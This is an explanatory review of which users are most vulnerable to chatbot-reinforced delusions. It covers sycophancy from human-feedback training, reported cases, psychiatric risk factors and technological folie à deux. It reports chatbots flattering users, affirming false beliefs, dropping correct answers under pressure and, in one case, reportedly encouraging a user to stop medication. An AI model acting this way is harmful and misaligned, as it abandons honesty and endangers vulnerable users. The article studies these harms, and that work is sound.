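# Which users are most vulnerable to having delusions reinforced by chatbots, and why

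## What a delusion is and what "AI psychosis" refers to

Some people have developed delusions, or become more convinced of existing ones, during long conversations with AI chatbots. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words. Typically, in reported cases, the person began with everyday questions and came to believe in a cosmic mission, a conspiracy or a romance with a conscious machine. Newspapers called this "AI psychosis". The term is not in any diagnostic manual, and psychiatrists disagree about whether it describes anything new. A more cautious term is "AI-associated delusions", which means delusions that begin or worsen during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them.

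Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and only a small minority seem to have delusions reinforced by them. Working out who they are requires some terms from psychiatry and AI.

### Delusions, psychosis and mania

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person holds despite strong contrary evidence and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, and shows that both are based on this fixity. Common themes are persecution, grandeur and love.

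Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that the classic features of a delusion are certainty, resistance to argument and impossible content, but that a delusion can lack any of them. For example, a man's belief that his wife is unfaithful can be a delusion even if she is, if he bases it on the way the curtains hang. These features also don't cleanly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiracy thinking.

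Delusional beliefs also vary in conviction (how sure the person is), preoccupation (how much of the day the belief takes up) and distress (how much it upsets them). Someone might half suspect that colleagues read his email, think about it once a week and not be bothered. A year later he might be certain, think of nothing else and be afraid to go to work. Conviction, preoccupation and distress don't always increase together. A person with the grandiose belief that she has solved physics may be completely certain and absorbed but very happy, which gives her little reason to seek help. This matters for chatbot users because, according to Au Yeung and colleagues, the delusions in reported chatbot cases are more often grandiose than persecutory.

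Psychosis is a state of lost contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing what is not there) and disorganised thought. Current diagnostic manuals list its features without defining the word. An older edition of the American manual used the phrase "gross impairment in reality testing". Reality testing means checking a belief against evidence and other people's views. Most people do this without noticing, for example when they mention an idea to a friend and watch the friend's face. Nielsen and Osler think the phrase makes psychosis sound all-or-nothing. They emphasise a person's estrangement from the world they share with others.

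First-episode psychosis is the first time a person has a psychotic illness. The prodrome is the weeks to years before it, when the person has unusual ideas that are not yet fixed. Clinicians can be sure of a prodrome only in hindsight, since many people with odd ideas never become ill. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, a psychosis researcher at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes the early stage as confusing. She describes the people in it as "hungry for answers", and a chatbot supplies answers at any hour.

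Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, with little need for sleep and often grandiose ideas. It can occur with or without delusions, so someone who stays up until dawn drafting a plan to save the planet with a chatbot may be manic but not psychotic.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm the user regardless of whether what the user says has merit. The usual explanation is the way companies turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. People rate the model's answers or choose between pairs of them. A second program learns from those ratings to predict how highly a person would rate an answer, and the company adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its weakness is that raters prefer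 answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate, according to research that Au Yeung and colleagues review.

If raters slightly prefer agreeable answers, training can turn that into a much stronger tendency to agree, even if nobody intends it. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. The rating program learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher. Training then favours whatever scores highest, so the agreeable answer keeps winning when two answers are otherwise equal, and the finished model may agree far more often than 55 times in 100.

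Tests of finished models are consistent with the idea that sycophancy comes from training on human feedback. In SycEval, which uses mathematics and medical questions, models dropped a correct answer to match a user's mistaken belief in 14.66% of cases. In SYCON-Bench, which applies pressure over several turns, models usually gave way within a few turns, and the training meant to make them better assistants made the problem worse. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, still describe the origin in human feedback as a hypothesis. They also warn that writers use "sycophancy" loosely, for anything from endorsing a belief to elaborating on it or mirroring a mood.

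Customers also push companies to make chatbots agreeable after release. Nielsen and Osler report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made its GPT-5 model less agreeable after public criticism, then restored some of the warmth within weeks because users found it cold.

Flattery from a chatbot is usually a nuisance, but for someone forming a delusion it removes the disagreement that might have led them to reconsider. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot make a false belief stronger or more elaborate over a series of exchanges.

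### From an editorial to a headline

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised the possibility that chatbots could trigger psychosis before anyone had documented a case. He did so in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises his argument that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought this dissonance could trigger psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. His hypothetical examples included a person who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot and another who believed he had devised a planet-saving climate plan with its help.

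The press began reporting real cases in the spring of 2025. *Rolling Stone* described a man who took ChatGPT for a divine mentor after it had given him titles such as "spiral starchild". *The New York Times* profiled Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a simulation and was soon talking to it for up to 16 hours a day. It reportedly encouraged him to stop taking his medication. Monthly views of Østergaard's editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. That spring, OpenAI also released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that critics had called overly sycophantic. Because the press attention and the more flattering model came at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the surge in stories how much each contributed.

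At first, researchers had little evidence beyond press reports. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues gathered 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported, and later extended the collection to 20. Three themes recurred: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a sentient or godlike AI, and a belief that the AI returned the user's love. In a second editorial that August, Østergaard called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" that chatbots play a causal role, but added that his opinion was uninteresting until someone had tested it.

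### The dispute over the label

An obvious complaint about "AI psychosis" is that most reported cases involve delusions without the other signs of psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues compared the manuals' symptom lists with published accounts:

| Sign of psychosis | What clinicians look for | What accounts of chatbot cases describe |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Fixed beliefs that withstand contrary evidence | The main feature, often about the AI's sentience, special knowledge or love |
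| Hallucinations | Perceptions with no outside source | Rare; more often a "voice" or intention read into on-screen text |
| Disorganised thought | Speech that loses its thread | Not prominent; some long, rambling co-writing with the chatbot |
| Disorganised behaviour | Bizarre or purposeless acts | Life arranged around the chatbot, at the cost of sleep, work and relationships |
| Negative symptoms | Flattened emotion, loss of drive and sociability | Withdrawal from people, with intense attention to the chatbot |
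| Passivity | A sense that an outside force controls one's thoughts or acts | Willing deference to the chatbot's advice |

The right-hand column is based on news stories and case reports, and a journalist with a transcript can see what someone believed much more easily than whether they heard voices. The columns may therefore differ less than they appear to, but the difference is still large enough to make "delusions" the safer word.

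Au Yeung and colleagues also list possible benefits of recognising a distinct condition. A name would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use, much as listing gaming disorder in ICD-11 drew attention to harmful gaming. Agreed criteria would let researchers count and compare cases. Regulators could log harms as they do the side effects of medicines, treatment could address chatbot use directly, and companies would find the problem harder to ignore. Nielsen and Osler oppose the diagnosis but grant that the alarming label has political uses.

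Having a category would bring those benefits whether or not it matched a distinct condition. The argument that the condition is distinct rests on how the delusions form. People have long had delusions about radios and televisions, but those devices don't respond to what a person says. In the chatbot cases, the replies add new material to the belief, tailored to the person, for as long as the person keeps typing. Some researchers compare this to *folie à deux*, in which one person's delusion passes to a close companion, though the comparison is loose because a chatbot has no delusion to pass on.

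Sceptics reply that the involvement of chatbots does not make these cases a new illness. One of the oldest descriptions of what looks like schizophrenia, from 1810, concerns James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, see the chatbot cases as a modern form of a familiar illness, but accept that a medium that responds to the user may change the risk. Nielsen and Osler add that the subject of a delusion is a poor guide to the disorder behind it. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but these conditions need different treatment. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many chatbot cases are acute and transient psychotic disorder, an existing diagnosis for episodes that start suddenly and clear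 up within days or weeks.

Whether chatbots cause psychosis is also disputed. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he mentions a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, but they don't cause it. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis on their own, clinics would probably be seeing far more of it. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that he expected a wave of patients that never came. This is evidence against a large effect, but a rare effect spread over hundreds of millions of users could easily go unnoticed in any single clinic.

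The label may also do harm. People can apply it to someone who has merely grown fond of a chatbot, and fear of the word can keep others from telling a doctor or a relative what is going on. People already use it for emotional dependence and for mania without psychosis, while it draws attention away from other problems, such as repeated reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that a chatbot's replies can reinforce a delusion in a way that television cannot, and neither has evidence that the resulting illness differs in its course or treatment. Most of the practical benefits of a new diagnosis are also available without one. For example, a doctor can already ask about chatbot use. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, Hudon and Stip (2025) use the phrase "AI psychosis" only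 as a description and propose no new syndrome.

### Four roles a chatbot can play

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous proposed avoiding the dispute by asking what part the chatbot played in a given case. They name four possibilities. The examples here are invented.

A chatbot acts as a catalyst when it sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. For example, a healthy retired engineer spends a month discussing prime numbers with a chatbot and becomes certain that he has found the code that runs the universe. A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it worsens symptoms that were already there. A woman with schizophrenia who has been well for years wonders whether the van outside is watching her. The chatbot replies as if the suspicion were reasonable, and within two weeks she is sure the van is watching her.

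As a co-author, the chatbot helps build a story that develops over time and pushes the user towards risky action. For example, a man with a grudge against a former employer writes a nightly thriller with a chatbot, starts to believe he is its hero, and sets out to enact the next chapter. As an object, the chatbot is what the delusion is about. For example, a student decides the chatbot is a captive mind signalling to her through its spelling mistakes.

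The roles overlap because they are defined by different things. Whether a chatbot is a catalyst or an amplifier depends on the person's state beforehand, whether it is a co-author depends on what it contributed, and whether it is the object depends on what the belief is about. The engineer's chatbot could be both catalyst and co-author.

Torous considers true catalyst cases very rare, and they are hard to prove, since someone would have to show that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. News stories often leave out family history. The prodrome adds to the difficulty, because a person whose unusual ideas began six months earlier, and who told nobody, has no diagnosis on file and looks like a catalyst case. In the blog essay *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, Lehrer interprets the typology as placing prodromal symptoms under amplifier, which is sensible but requires knowing that the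 symptoms were there. Psychiatric News reported that when clinicians at Vanderbilt applied the roles to patient records, amplifier was the most common.

### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

"Vulnerable users" can mean people who are more likely to develop a delusion, to have an existing delusion strengthened, or to come to serious harm. The same person can be at high risk of one and low risk of another. For example, a man who has believed for twenty years that he is of royal blood cannot newly develop that delusion. A flattering chatbot might well entrench it, but he may still live with it peacefully all his life. A woman who has believed for only two days that she can fly may be in great danger.

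Each meaning also requires a different comparison. Researchers have to follow people without delusions to learn who develops them, follow people who already have delusions to learn whose grow stronger, and compare outcomes among people with delusions to learn who comes to harm. Press reports and lawsuits mostly cover cases that ended badly, so they are a poor guide to who was likely to become deluded.

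The same care applies to risk factors, which are traits or circumstances that make an outcome more likely without necessarily causing it. Torous lists very long conversations and a belief that the chatbot is sentient among the circumstances often present when harm occurs. Either could help produce a delusion or be an early sign that one has already begun. Later sections keep the three meanings apart because a finding about one may not hold for the others.

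## Who develops delusions, according to psychiatry

Psychiatric research that predates chatbots offers theories of how delusions form and a list of risk factors, each of which implies a testable prediction about chatbot users. Most of this research concerns schizophrenia and related illnesses, in which persecutory delusions are the most common kind. It may therefore apply less well to the chatbot cases, which more often involve grandiose delusions.

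### Vulnerability and stress

Most theories start from the stress-vulnerability model, in which a person becomes ill when stress acts on a genetic, biological or psychological predisposition. This explains why an experience that harms one person leaves most people unharmed. A very vulnerable person might become psychotic after a week of poor sleep, while someone less vulnerable might get through poor sleep, a divorce and the loss of a job without any symptoms.

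The model is also hard to prove wrong, because anyone who falls ill was, by definition, vulnerable enough. To test it, researchers have to measure vulnerability before the illness begins, and they rarely can. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 published models of why delusions last. Most of the proposed factors occur more often in people with delusions, but no model has good evidence for its causal claims.

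### When ordinary things seem significant

Salience is the quality that makes something grab attention and feel important, and the brain chemical dopamine helps to assign it. Normally the brain releases dopamine in response to something relevant, such as the smell of food or a sudden noise. In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience*, Kapur (2003) proposed that before a psychotic episode the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, so that irrelevant things feel important. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* gives the example of a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. A person with mild unusual ideas might wonder whether it is a sign, while a person in a psychotic episode may be convinced that it is a warning.

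Kapur describes how delusions typically develop. At first the person's senses seem sharper and small details become fascinating. The person then feels that something is going on and grows anxious because they can't say what. This can last for days or years. Eventually they arrive at an explanation, which is the delusion, and feel relief because the strange experiences make sense. From then on they find confirmation everywhere, including in strangers' glances and newsreaders' lapel pins.

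The explanation draws on what the person already knows and cares about. Kapur suggests that the same disturbance in the brain is more likely to lead a patient in Toronto to blame the Canadian police and a patient in Africa to blame a shaman. By the same reasoning, someone who talks to a chatbot all day would probably include it in the delusion, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the illness.

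Brain scans support part of this theory, since patients with schizophrenia make and release more dopamine while they are psychotic. As Kapur's theory predicts, patients who take antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine, often report that the belief no longer bothers them much, although they still think it is true. However, Kapur accepts that the dopamine problem may not be the original fault, and that most accounts of the early stage come from patients looking back after they became ill. The theory is also better at explaining why a person would look for an explanation than why they would settle on an implausible one.

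### From a strange experience to a fixed belief

Garety, Kuipers and colleagues (2001), in *A cognitive model of the positive symptoms of psychosis*, focused on how people interpret unusual experiences. Suppose a man hears his name in the noise of a fan. He might decide that he is tired and go to bed. If he is anxious, distrusts other people and has nobody to ask, he might instead decide that his neighbours are taunting him, and in the model this interpretation turns the odd experience into a symptom.

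Some healthy people have hallucinations for years without needing treatment, which fits the model. According to *You read my mind*, they tend to see their experiences as spiritual or neutral and feel more in control of them than patients do. But their hallucinations are also less frequent, so their calm interpretation could partly result from having milder experiences.

Reasoning habits also play a role in the model. The best known is jumping to conclusions, which psychologists usually measure with coloured beads. *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability* (Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues, 2021) used a version with two jars, one holding 60% blue beads and 40% red, and the other the reverse. The computer shows beads from one jar, one at a time, and the participant decides when to guess which jar it is. Guessing after one or two beads counts as jumping to conclusions.

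That is little evidence. If both jars are equally likely at the start, each blue bead multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly blue jar by 60/40, or 1.5, and each red bead divides them by 1.5. The sequence began with blue and then red, so after two beads the odds were back to even. After all 20 beads (12 blue and 8 red), the odds were 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5 to 1, so even a participant who waited for every bead could be only about 84% sure.

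*Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* (Ward and Garety, 2019) reviews more than 50 studies of jumping to conclusions. In one meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), the odds of jumping to conclusions were four to six times as high in people with psychosis as in healthy people or people with other mental health problems. The link with delusions in particular was much weaker. Among people with psychosis, the odds were only about 1.5 times as high in those with delusions as in those without.

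Tripoli and colleagues then tested 817 people with first-episode psychosis and 1,294 people from the general population. Differences in IQ statistically accounted for 79% of the gap between the groups in jumping to conclusions, and among the patients this tendency was unrelated to delusions. But healthy participants who decided sooner reported more unusual experiences, even after allowing for IQ. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* reports an even weaker difference between groups, with 53% of 300 patients jumping to conclusions against 41% of 51 healthy people, which could have been due to chance. Hasty reasoning may make unusual ideas more likely in the general population, but it is a poor predictor of which patients will have delusions.

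Difficulty changing one's mind may matter more. When interviewers ask patients whether they could possibly be mistaken about their delusion, about half say no, and only around a quarter can suggest another explanation. Ward and Garety report that this inflexibility is more strongly linked to grandiose delusions than to persecutory ones, which is relevant to the chatbot cases. The argument is somewhat circular, since refusing to consider being wrong is close to the definition of a delusion.

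To avoid that problem, psychologists also use neutral stories. A participant reads an ambiguous scene, rates several interpretations, and then gets further details that rule some of them out. People with schizophrenia tend to keep believing the ruled-out interpretations. In *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) graded 16 meta-analyses and judged the evidence for this bias too weak to rely on. However, *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* found that difficulty updating beliefs was the only factor associated with how firmly patients held their delusions.

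A person could ignore contrary evidence by never looking for it, or by looking and not changing their mind. Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024), in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, separated the two by letting participants choose whether to see clarifying pictures. People with more psychosis-like traits looked for information as readily as others but revised their beliefs less. If that also holds for chatbot users, a person with a growing delusion might ask a chatbot many questions and keep the belief even when some of the answers contradict it.

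### Previous illness and family history

People who have already had a psychotic illness are clearly at high risk. Kapur reports that symptoms return in the vast majority of patients who stop taking antipsychotics, usually with the same themes as before. In experiments, a single dose of amphetamine does not make most people psychotic, but it predictably brings back old symptoms for a while in people who have been psychotic before. Because researchers gave both groups the drug, this is good evidence that a previous illness changes how a person responds to a trigger.

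The best evidence on family history comes from population registers. *Common genetic determinants of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in Swedish families* (Lichtenstein et al., 2009) used records on more than two million families. Full siblings of people with schizophrenia had about nine times the usual risk of schizophrenia, and full siblings of people with bipolar disorder had about eight times the usual risk of bipolar disorder. Children with a biological parent who had bipolar disorder also had a raised risk of schizophrenia, even when another family had adopted them, which points to genes as well as upbringing. Most relatives still stay well, because nine times a risk of roughly 1% is about 9%.

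Family history shows who is vulnerable to delusions, but not what triggers an episode. If family history matters for chatbot users, people who develop a first delusion during heavy use should have more affected relatives than equally heavy users who stay well. In people who have been ill before, old delusions should return and now include the chatbot.

### Sleep loss

Sleep has the strongest experimental evidence of any factor here. Waters, Chiu and colleagues (2018), in *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis*, gathered 21 studies in which 760 healthy people stayed awake for between one and eleven nights. Ethics committees would no longer allow the longer ones, so most of what is known about extreme sleep loss comes from old experiments. Symptoms appeared in much the same order in each study:

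| Time awake | Typical effects |
|---|---|
| 24 to 48 hours | Anxiety, irritability, distorted vision, a feeling of unreality, losing track of time |
| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations and disordered thinking |
| From 72 hours | Delusions |
| Around five days | A state resembling acute psychosis, with firmly held delusions and aggression |

One participant believed he was on secret missions for the president. Another became certain that the other volunteers planned to stab him with a penknife. Participants at first doubted the strange things they saw. When the strange sights continued, participants gradually accepted them as real, and only then became deluded. This sequence is close to the one Kapur describes, but took only a few days.

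Most participants recovered after sleeping, although some stayed confused, manic or deluded for days or weeks. At least two of them had a history of mental illness, as the stress-vulnerability model would predict. The experiments were stressful in ways besides sleep loss, nearly nine in ten participants were men, and many of the studies were tiny. In the largest, 350 soldiers stayed awake for 112 hours and only 11% reported changes in perception. Still, severe sleep loss can clearly cause psychotic symptoms in healthy people.

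Chatbot users are more likely to sleep badly for weeks than to stay awake for three days. The best evidence on prolonged poor sleep comes from *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, a trial by Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017). They recruited 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 British universities and randomly assigned half to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia and half to their usual care. If insomnia contributes to psychotic experiences, treating it should reduce them.

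After ten weeks, the treated students slept much better. They also had less paranoia and fewer hallucinations, but these improvements were small, at 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations. The difference in paranoia was about two points on a scale from 16 to 80. Better sleep accounted for 58% of the treatment's effect on paranoia. In the other direction, early changes in paranoia accounted for only about 4% of the improvement in sleep.

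Half of the participants dropped out, more from the treated group than from the comparison group, and only 18% of the treated group reached the last session. The results held up in several checks for missing data, but the students reported their own symptoms and few were seriously ill. In *Cognitive behavioural treatment of insomnia in individuals with persistent persecutory delusions*, patients' delusions also eased after sleep therapy, though that pilot trial had no comparison group. It is reasonable to conclude that ordinary insomnia is a small cause of paranoia, but nobody has shown that it produces full delusions in people who were well.

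Treated students did worse on one OASIS measure, with about twice the odds of scoring above the questionnaire's cut-off for mania. Freeman and colleagues suggest that some may have become more manic, or that the higher scores may only reflect improved mood, since the questionnaire asks about cheerfulness, confidence and energy. An excited chatbot user could likewise score above the cut-off without being manic.

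In all but one of the 21 sleep-loss studies, participants' perception changed, mostly their vision, and usually before any delusions appeared. Hallucinations are rare in accounts of the chatbot cases, so extreme sleep loss alone probably doesn't explain most of those cases. If sleep loss contributes, users should become more convinced of their delusions in the days after short nights, and some should become less certain after several nights of proper sleep.

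### Isolation and loneliness

Isolation means having few relationships, while loneliness means feeling that one's relationships are not enough. A person can have either without the other. *To what extent does severity of loneliness vary* cites a study in which people with psychosis were more isolated but less lonely than people with mood disorders.

About 80% of people with psychosis are lonely, compared with 35% of the general population, according to figures cited in *A randomised feasibility trial comparing group and individual format GROUPS FOR HEALTH*. Lonelier people also tend to have more severe symptoms. Two meta-analyses included in *Associations between constructs related to social relationships and mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, found a moderate link. But most of the underlying studies measured loneliness and symptoms at the same time, so they can't show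 which came first. The only review limited to studies that followed people over time found no studies on whether loneliness affects the later course of psychosis.

There is some evidence that psychotic symptoms also lead to loneliness. In *Elevated prodromal psychotic symptoms lead to impaired social functioning via loneliness*, a study that followed people over time, early symptoms led to loneliness, which then led to more difficulty in social life. *The experience of loneliness among people with psychosis* draws on 41 interview-based studies, in which people said that withdrawal, loneliness and psychosis each made the others worse.

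Isolation could plausibly help a delusion last, because an isolated person has fewer people to question it. Lincoln and colleagues find this idea in several of the models they review, but point out that it can't be the whole explanation, since some people stay deluded while seeing friends and family every day. The evidence so far shows an association but doesn't establish that isolation is a cause.

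The difference between isolation and loneliness matters more with chatbots, because a chatbot might relieve a person's loneliness while leaving them just as isolated, or more so. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that emotional dependence on chatbots deepens withdrawal. If the risk comes mainly from lacking other people's views, users with nobody to confide in should be more vulnerable even when they don't feel lonely. If it comes mainly from wanting company, lonely users should be more vulnerable even when they have plenty of people around them, perhaps especially to the belief that the chatbot loves them.

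### Cannabis and stimulants

Psychosis is more common among people who use a lot of cannabis, and the risk rises with the amount used. *Meta-analysis of the Association Between the Level of Cannabis Use and Risk of Psychosis* (Marconi et al., 2016) pooled ten studies with about 67,000 people and found that the heaviest users had about 3.9 times the odds of psychosis or related symptoms that non-users had. This pattern is what one would expect if cannabis were a cause, but some people may have a genetic tendency towards both cannabis use and psychosis, and others may start smoking more because early symptoms upset them. Most researchers think cannabis contributes to psychosis in some people, but the figure of 3.9 probably overstates its causal effect.

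The evidence that stimulants can cause psychosis is stronger. Kapur notes that amphetamine releases dopamine and that repeated use can lead to a state resembling schizophrenia. Doctors prescribe lower doses and supervise their use, so the risk from prescriptions is a separate question. *Risk of Incident Psychosis and Mania With Prescription Amphetamines* (Moran et al., 2024) compared 1,374 patients aged 16 to 35, in hospital with a first episode of psychosis or mania, with 2,748 patients admitted for other psychiatric problems. Those who had taken a prescribed amphetamine in the past month had about 2.7 times the odds of being in the psychosis or mania group, and those on high doses about 5.3 times. Methylphenidate, the other main stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), carried no extra risk.

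The differences between doses and between drugs make a causal effect more likely but don't prove one. A doctor could mistake the poor concentration of early psychosis for ADHD and prescribe a stimulant, in which case the illness would have led to the prescription.

Stimulants also keep people awake, which makes it hard to separate their effect from that of sleep loss. Someone taking a high dose might talk to a chatbot all night and become deluded from the drug, the lost sleep, the conversation or all three. If high-dose amphetamine use raises the risk of delusions among chatbot users, the same person should have them more often in weeks of high-dose use than in other weeks, with little or no such difference for methylphenidate. If cannabis raises the risk, daily users should be more likely to develop delusions than occasional users who spend just as long with chatbots.

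### Trauma and bereavement

*Childhood Adversities Increase the Risk of Psychosis* (Varese et al., 2012) pooled 36 studies of abuse, neglect, bullying and the loss of a parent. People with such experiences had about 2.8 times the odds of psychosis. The link appeared in studies that followed people over time as well as in those that asked patients about their past, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain all of it. But poverty or parents' mental illness could raise the risk of both adversity and psychosis. The evidence favours some causal effect but doesn't show how large it is.

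How trauma leads to delusions is less clear. One theory is that people who experience trauma learn to expect harm from others, so they choose threatening explanations for odd events. Samson and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that looked for reasoning biases linking childhood trauma to psychosis and found the evidence too poor to say which ones, if any, were involved.

There is less evidence on bereavement. *Severe bereavement stress during the prenatal and childhood periods and risk of psychosis in later life* (Abel et al., 2014) followed nearly a million people born in Sweden and found that those who lost a close relative in childhood had about 17% higher odds of psychosis. The increase is small, and we can infer little from it about adults who start talking to a chatbot after someone dies.

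If trauma leads to delusions by making people expect harm, traumatised users should be more likely to develop persecutory delusions than grandiose ones. They might believe, for instance, that the chatbot is spying on them. Bereavement should affect the content of delusions more than how many people develop them. A grieving user would be more likely than others, for example, to believe that a dead relative is speaking through the chatbot.

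### Age

Psychotic illness usually begins in early adulthood. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi et al., 2022) pooled 192 studies and found that schizophrenia and related disorders most often start at about 20, with half of cases beginning by 25. Age itself is not a cause, but young adults are still developing biologically, and many are also leaving home, sleeping irregularly and trying drugs for the first time. Studies of age at onset can't separate the effects of these changes.

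Young adults also tend to use chatbots a lot, so counting cases by age alone would be misleading. Comparing people who become deluded with equally heavy users who do not would be more informative. If chatbots mostly accompany illnesses that were about to begin anyway, first episodes among heavy users should cluster in the late teens and twenties. Many first episodes in people in their forties or fifties would suggest another explanation, such as mania, a drug reaction, a medical illness or a larger role for the chatbot.

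### Early signs that look like causes

Several of these risk factors are also early symptoms. Waters and colleagues note that clinicians regard insomnia as a symptom of the prodrome. Withdrawal from friends is another common early sign. *The role of sleep dysfunction in the occurrence of delusions and hallucinations* quotes an early description of patients whose delusions made them refuse to sleep, because they wanted to know what went on at night or feared an attack.

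In an invented example, a student starts sleeping badly in January and stops seeing her friends in February. In March she begins talking to a chatbot for six hours a day, and by April she is sure that it has chosen her for a mission. Her poor sleep and isolation may have led to both the chatbot use and the delusion, or a psychotic illness may have begun in December and caused everything that followed. The chatbot may also have made a developing illness much worse by keeping her up later and replacing the friends who might have questioned her idea. A doctor who met her in April could not tell from these four facts which explanation was right.

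As the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma pointed out, heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom. People in the prodrome, the period of early symptoms before psychosis, might turn to a chatbot to explain the feeling of significance that Kapur describes. Because a prodrome can last for years, asking about someone's sleep and friendships before they started using the chatbot doesn't settle whether the illness or the chatbot use came first.

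Some study designs can separate these possibilities better than others. Researchers can measure sleep, social contact, chatbot use and unusual beliefs every day, then check which tends to change first. Waters and colleagues report that patients who sleep less have worse symptoms about a day later, which is hard to explain if the sleep loss is only a result of the symptoms. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing one factor in a randomly chosen group, as the OASIS trial did with insomnia. Hospital records and published cases usually start when someone is already ill, so they can show that a patient slept badly and was alone, but seldom why.

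## How agreement from a chatbot could strengthen a belief

If the chatbot did worsen the student's developing illness, the most obvious way it could have done so is by agreeing with her. Researchers have two main explanations of how agreement could turn a passing idea into a firm belief. One starts from an old psychiatric diagnosis, *folie à deux*, and the other from the mathematics of weighing evidence. Sceptics reply that people also built delusions around radio and television, which could not agree with them.

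### Folie à deux

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a delusion that two close and usually isolated people share. Lasègue and Falret coined the term in 1877. According to the case report *Folie a Deux*, they set three conditions: a more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is fairly plausible. For example, two sisters who live alone might both believe that the neighbours want to drive them out of their house.

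Shared psychotic disorder is rare. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* cites estimates of 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, and the current American diagnostic manual no longer lists the condition as a separate diagnosis. *Folie à deux*, a report on two mothers and their sons, notes that most people who live with a deluded relative never come to share the delusion, so close contact alone is not enough to pass a delusion on.

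*The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 pairs from reports published between 1993 and 2005 and compared them with 61 older ones. All but one of the newer pairs were family members, and about half were couples. Social isolation appeared in the reports of 64% of the newer cases and 84% of the older ones. But isolation was part of the original definition of folie à deux, so doctors may have looked for it and been more likely to publish cases that had it. Neither set of cases had a comparison group of equally close pairs in which the second person stayed well, so it is unclear how much isolation raises the risk.

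The second person was often ill too. In the newer cases, 12 of the 42 had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression. Doctors traditionally expected the second person to recover once the two were separated, but only 8 of the 42 were treated by separation alone. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with a deluded person may only set off an illness that the second person would have developed anyway. In the chatbot cases, too, the conversations may only have set off an illness that the user would have developed anyway.

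### Can a chatbot be the second person?

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other in a similar way. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, because of its training, replies as if the suspicion were reasonable. Like most people, the user gives more weight to support than to contradiction, so he becomes more certain and states the idea more strongly. The language model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so the user's stronger statement and the chatbot's earlier agreement both influence what the chatbot writes next.

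Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be at higher risk. People with psychosis may settle on a belief after little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer talking to a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then have fewer conversations with people who might question their beliefs. People with autistic traits may be more inclined to see human qualities in a chatbot. These are inferences from earlier research on each group, and the researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

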